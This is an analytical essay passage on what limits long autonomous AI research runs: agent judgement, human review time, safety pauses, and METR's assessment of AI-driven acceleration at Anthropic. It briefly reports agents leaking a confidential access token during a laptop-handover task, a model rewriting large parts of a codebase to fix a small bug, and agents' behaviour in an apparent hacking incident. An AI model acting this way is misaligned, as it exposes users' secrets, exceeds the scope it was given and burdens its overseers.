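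OpenAI's success rates seem to conflict with the idea that agents do worst where success is hard to check. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. This may be because an AI classifier judges success, and it is more likely to miss the flaws in an analysis that reads well than in infrastructure that has stopped working.

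### Is poor judgement a lack of experience?

An agent may choose badly because it lacks experts' experience or because it lacks a separate ability that they have. If it only lacks experience, poor judgement is mostly a learning problem, which the joint argument already covers. If it lacks a separate ability, it might keep choosing badly for some time even if it learned perfectly on the job.

The evaluation-design task fits the second explanation fairly well. METR's staff know from their own work which evaluations produce useful results, but the models had never worked there. A talented new employee's first designs might be poor too. Similarly, Patel notes that AI companies pay experts to demonstrate how to use particular software or build a financial model, and argues that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. Some work, such as a court case,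 can't even be practised in simulation.

The philosophy task is better evidence of a separate weakness. An argument contains most of what someone needs to judge it, so experience at a particular workplace should add little. But philosophers have years of practice at judging arguments, and a model's score also depends on whose ratings count as correct.

The designs got better over the past year although no model spent it working at METR, which also suggests that experience on the job isn't the whole explanation. Better general training probably accounts for some of the improvement, but newer models may also have learned from METR's published evaluations.

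An experiment could help tell the explanations apart. METR could ask the agent and some outside experts to design evaluations. It could then give both the same records of past designs, with METR staff's scores and comments, and ask them to try again. The staff would score all the designs without knowing who made them. The percentages below are invented examples of the share of designs the staff might consider useful.

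| | Before the records | After the records |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | 20% | 50% |
| Agent that lacks only experience of METR | 20% | 50% |
| Agent that learns poorly from experience | 20% | 25% |
| Agent with weaker judgement to begin with | 5% | 35% |

If an agent starts level with the outsiders but hardly improves, it has a learning problem. If it starts far behind, it lacks something the outsiders brought with them. That could still be experience gained over a career, but the agent would be unlikely to make it up in a ten-day run. METR could also train the agent's weights on the same records to find out whether written records were the obstacle.

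### How review limits the number of useful runs

Someone usually has to check an agent's work before relying on it, and checking only the final answer may not be enough. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes ShellBench, a test of personal tasks involving emails, calendars and bills. About 10% of the attempts that produced a generally correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. In a task about handing over a laptop, agents failed to conceal a confidential access token in 18.6% of attempts. A reviewer who checked only that the handover notes were complete could easily miss the token.

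People spend more time checking agents' work as agents do more of it. OpenAI's October average, mentioned earlier, was about 46 hours of agents' work per researcher per day. At that rate, spending ten minutes checking each hour of work would take a researcher more than seven and a half hours a day.

Some agents also create unnecessary work for reviewers. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports complaints that Claude Opus 5 rewrote large parts of a codebase to fix a small bug and created more review work than it saved. These complaints don't show how common the problem was, but a reviewer has to read every changed line, including those that didn't need changing.

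Suppose a lab runs 40 ten-day reproductions a month, like the one imagined earlier. Two researchers each have 30 hours a month to check the results. Each report takes five hours, because the reviewer has to read the code and repeat part of the experiment. If there are enough reports to fill the reviewers' time, then:

reliable results = (review hours / hours per report) × share of reports that are correct

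The two researchers can check 60 / 5 = 12 reports a month. If half are correct, the lab gets six reliable results.

| What changes | Reports checked | Share correct | Reliable results a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| The lab runs 80 reproductions | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| Agents become more accurate | 12 | 75% | 9 |
| Software screens the reports first | 12 | 82% | About 10 |
| Each report takes half as long to check | 24 | 50% | 12 |

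Extra chips for another 40 runs would add nothing, because the lab already has about 20 correct reports a month and doesn't know which ones they are. The screening software in the example rejects 80% of the wrong reports and 10% of the correct ones, so 22 of the original 40 remain, of which 18 are correct. With this software, the lab benefits from up to about 22 runs a month instead of 12, since screening the reports from 22 runs would leave about 12, the most it can check.

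A similar calculation gives the most that faster coding can speed up a whole project. A commenter discussing a forum post by METR's Thomas Kwa considers a project where half of the work is not coding and nothing can replace it. Even instant coding could then at most double output. If checking were the only work left for people and took a quarter of the original time, output could at most quadruple.

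Computers can do some of the checking. Software could verify the agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so people didn't have to read it all to know it was valid, though they did have to make sure the software was checking the right statement. No program can provide the same confirmation that a machine-learning experiment was a fair test of a paper's main claim.

Better models can also reduce the human time a job needs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. But the result was easy to check by timing the script, so the pilot is weaker evidence about research that takes careful reading.

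Longer runs need fewer final reports but not necessarily less supervision. In the reproduction by Nijkamp and colleagues, the agent referred 25 questions to a person in ten days. At that rate, a 90-day run would produce 225. One person could manage this, but supervising ten such runs would take more than four hours a day if each question took ten minutes to answer. Leaving all the checking until the end would be risky, because a wrong assumption on day five could spoil the next 85 days of work.

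### When an agent needs permission to continue

A company may also stop work it no longer considers safe. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in July 2026 after a security incident, and more memory or chips wouldn't have restarted that work sooner. OpenAI reports that its researchers' effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up significantly after it responded to the July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR has since investigated the agents' behaviour in what it calls a hacking incident.

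The pause affected training rather than a long run by an agent already in use. But a company worried about what an agent might do unsupervised could set a time limit, restrict its internet access, or require a person to approve certain actions. An agent that has to wait overnight for approval loses those hours however capable it is.

### METR's search for bottlenecks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence against a near-term bottleneck in AI research. According to Infobae, METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to internal test scores, data on computing power and interviews with staff.

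METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

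METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data that might prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it says it isn't confident in this part of the assessment.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). This is compatible with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reported in September that AI had not produced a sustained twofold acceleration and that the model was far from substituting for the company's researchers.

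Staff gave much higher estimates of how much AI helped them. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered the polls with little effort, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

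The figure of 1.9 is also uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The estimate could instead be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

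Outsiders disagree about what caused the acceleration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but spending on staff, experiments and running agents can also rise. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that the acceleration rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold back AI research, but that a shortage could still slow research later.

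The public can't resolve this from the published report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR, though that may be a good reason to withhold the details. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics question how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it relies on the company's cooperation. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR doesn't accept payment for its work,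 though AI companies have given it access to their models.

### Fast research without long runs

Even if METR is right about the pace of research, we can't infer from that what limits a single long run. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. The researchers can remember what happened last week, choose the next experiment and check the results, so the agents they use don't have to do all of this themselves.

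Suppose a researcher has a series of two-hour tasks. The researcher gives each one to an agent, spends 15 minutes checking the result, and redoes the failures from scratch. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, about the rate OpenAI reports for tasks of two to four hours, the researcher's average time per task is:

0.25 + 0.54 × 2 ≈ 1.33 hours

The researcher now works about one and a half times as fast, although no agent has worked on a task longer than two hours. A whole company could speed up this way even if every attempt at a 90-day run failed.

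METR also designed its list of possible bottlenecks for a different question, namely how quickly algorithms, computing power and data allow a company to build better models. An agent 60 days into a task might instead fail because it is relying on an outdated conclusion, or because its supervisor hasn't read the last three reports.

If models keep improving at the pace found in the assessment, the next ones may have better judgement and need less checking on long runs, even without a breakthrough in continual learning. But an index of easily checked tasks is a poor guide to how quickly judgement will improve.
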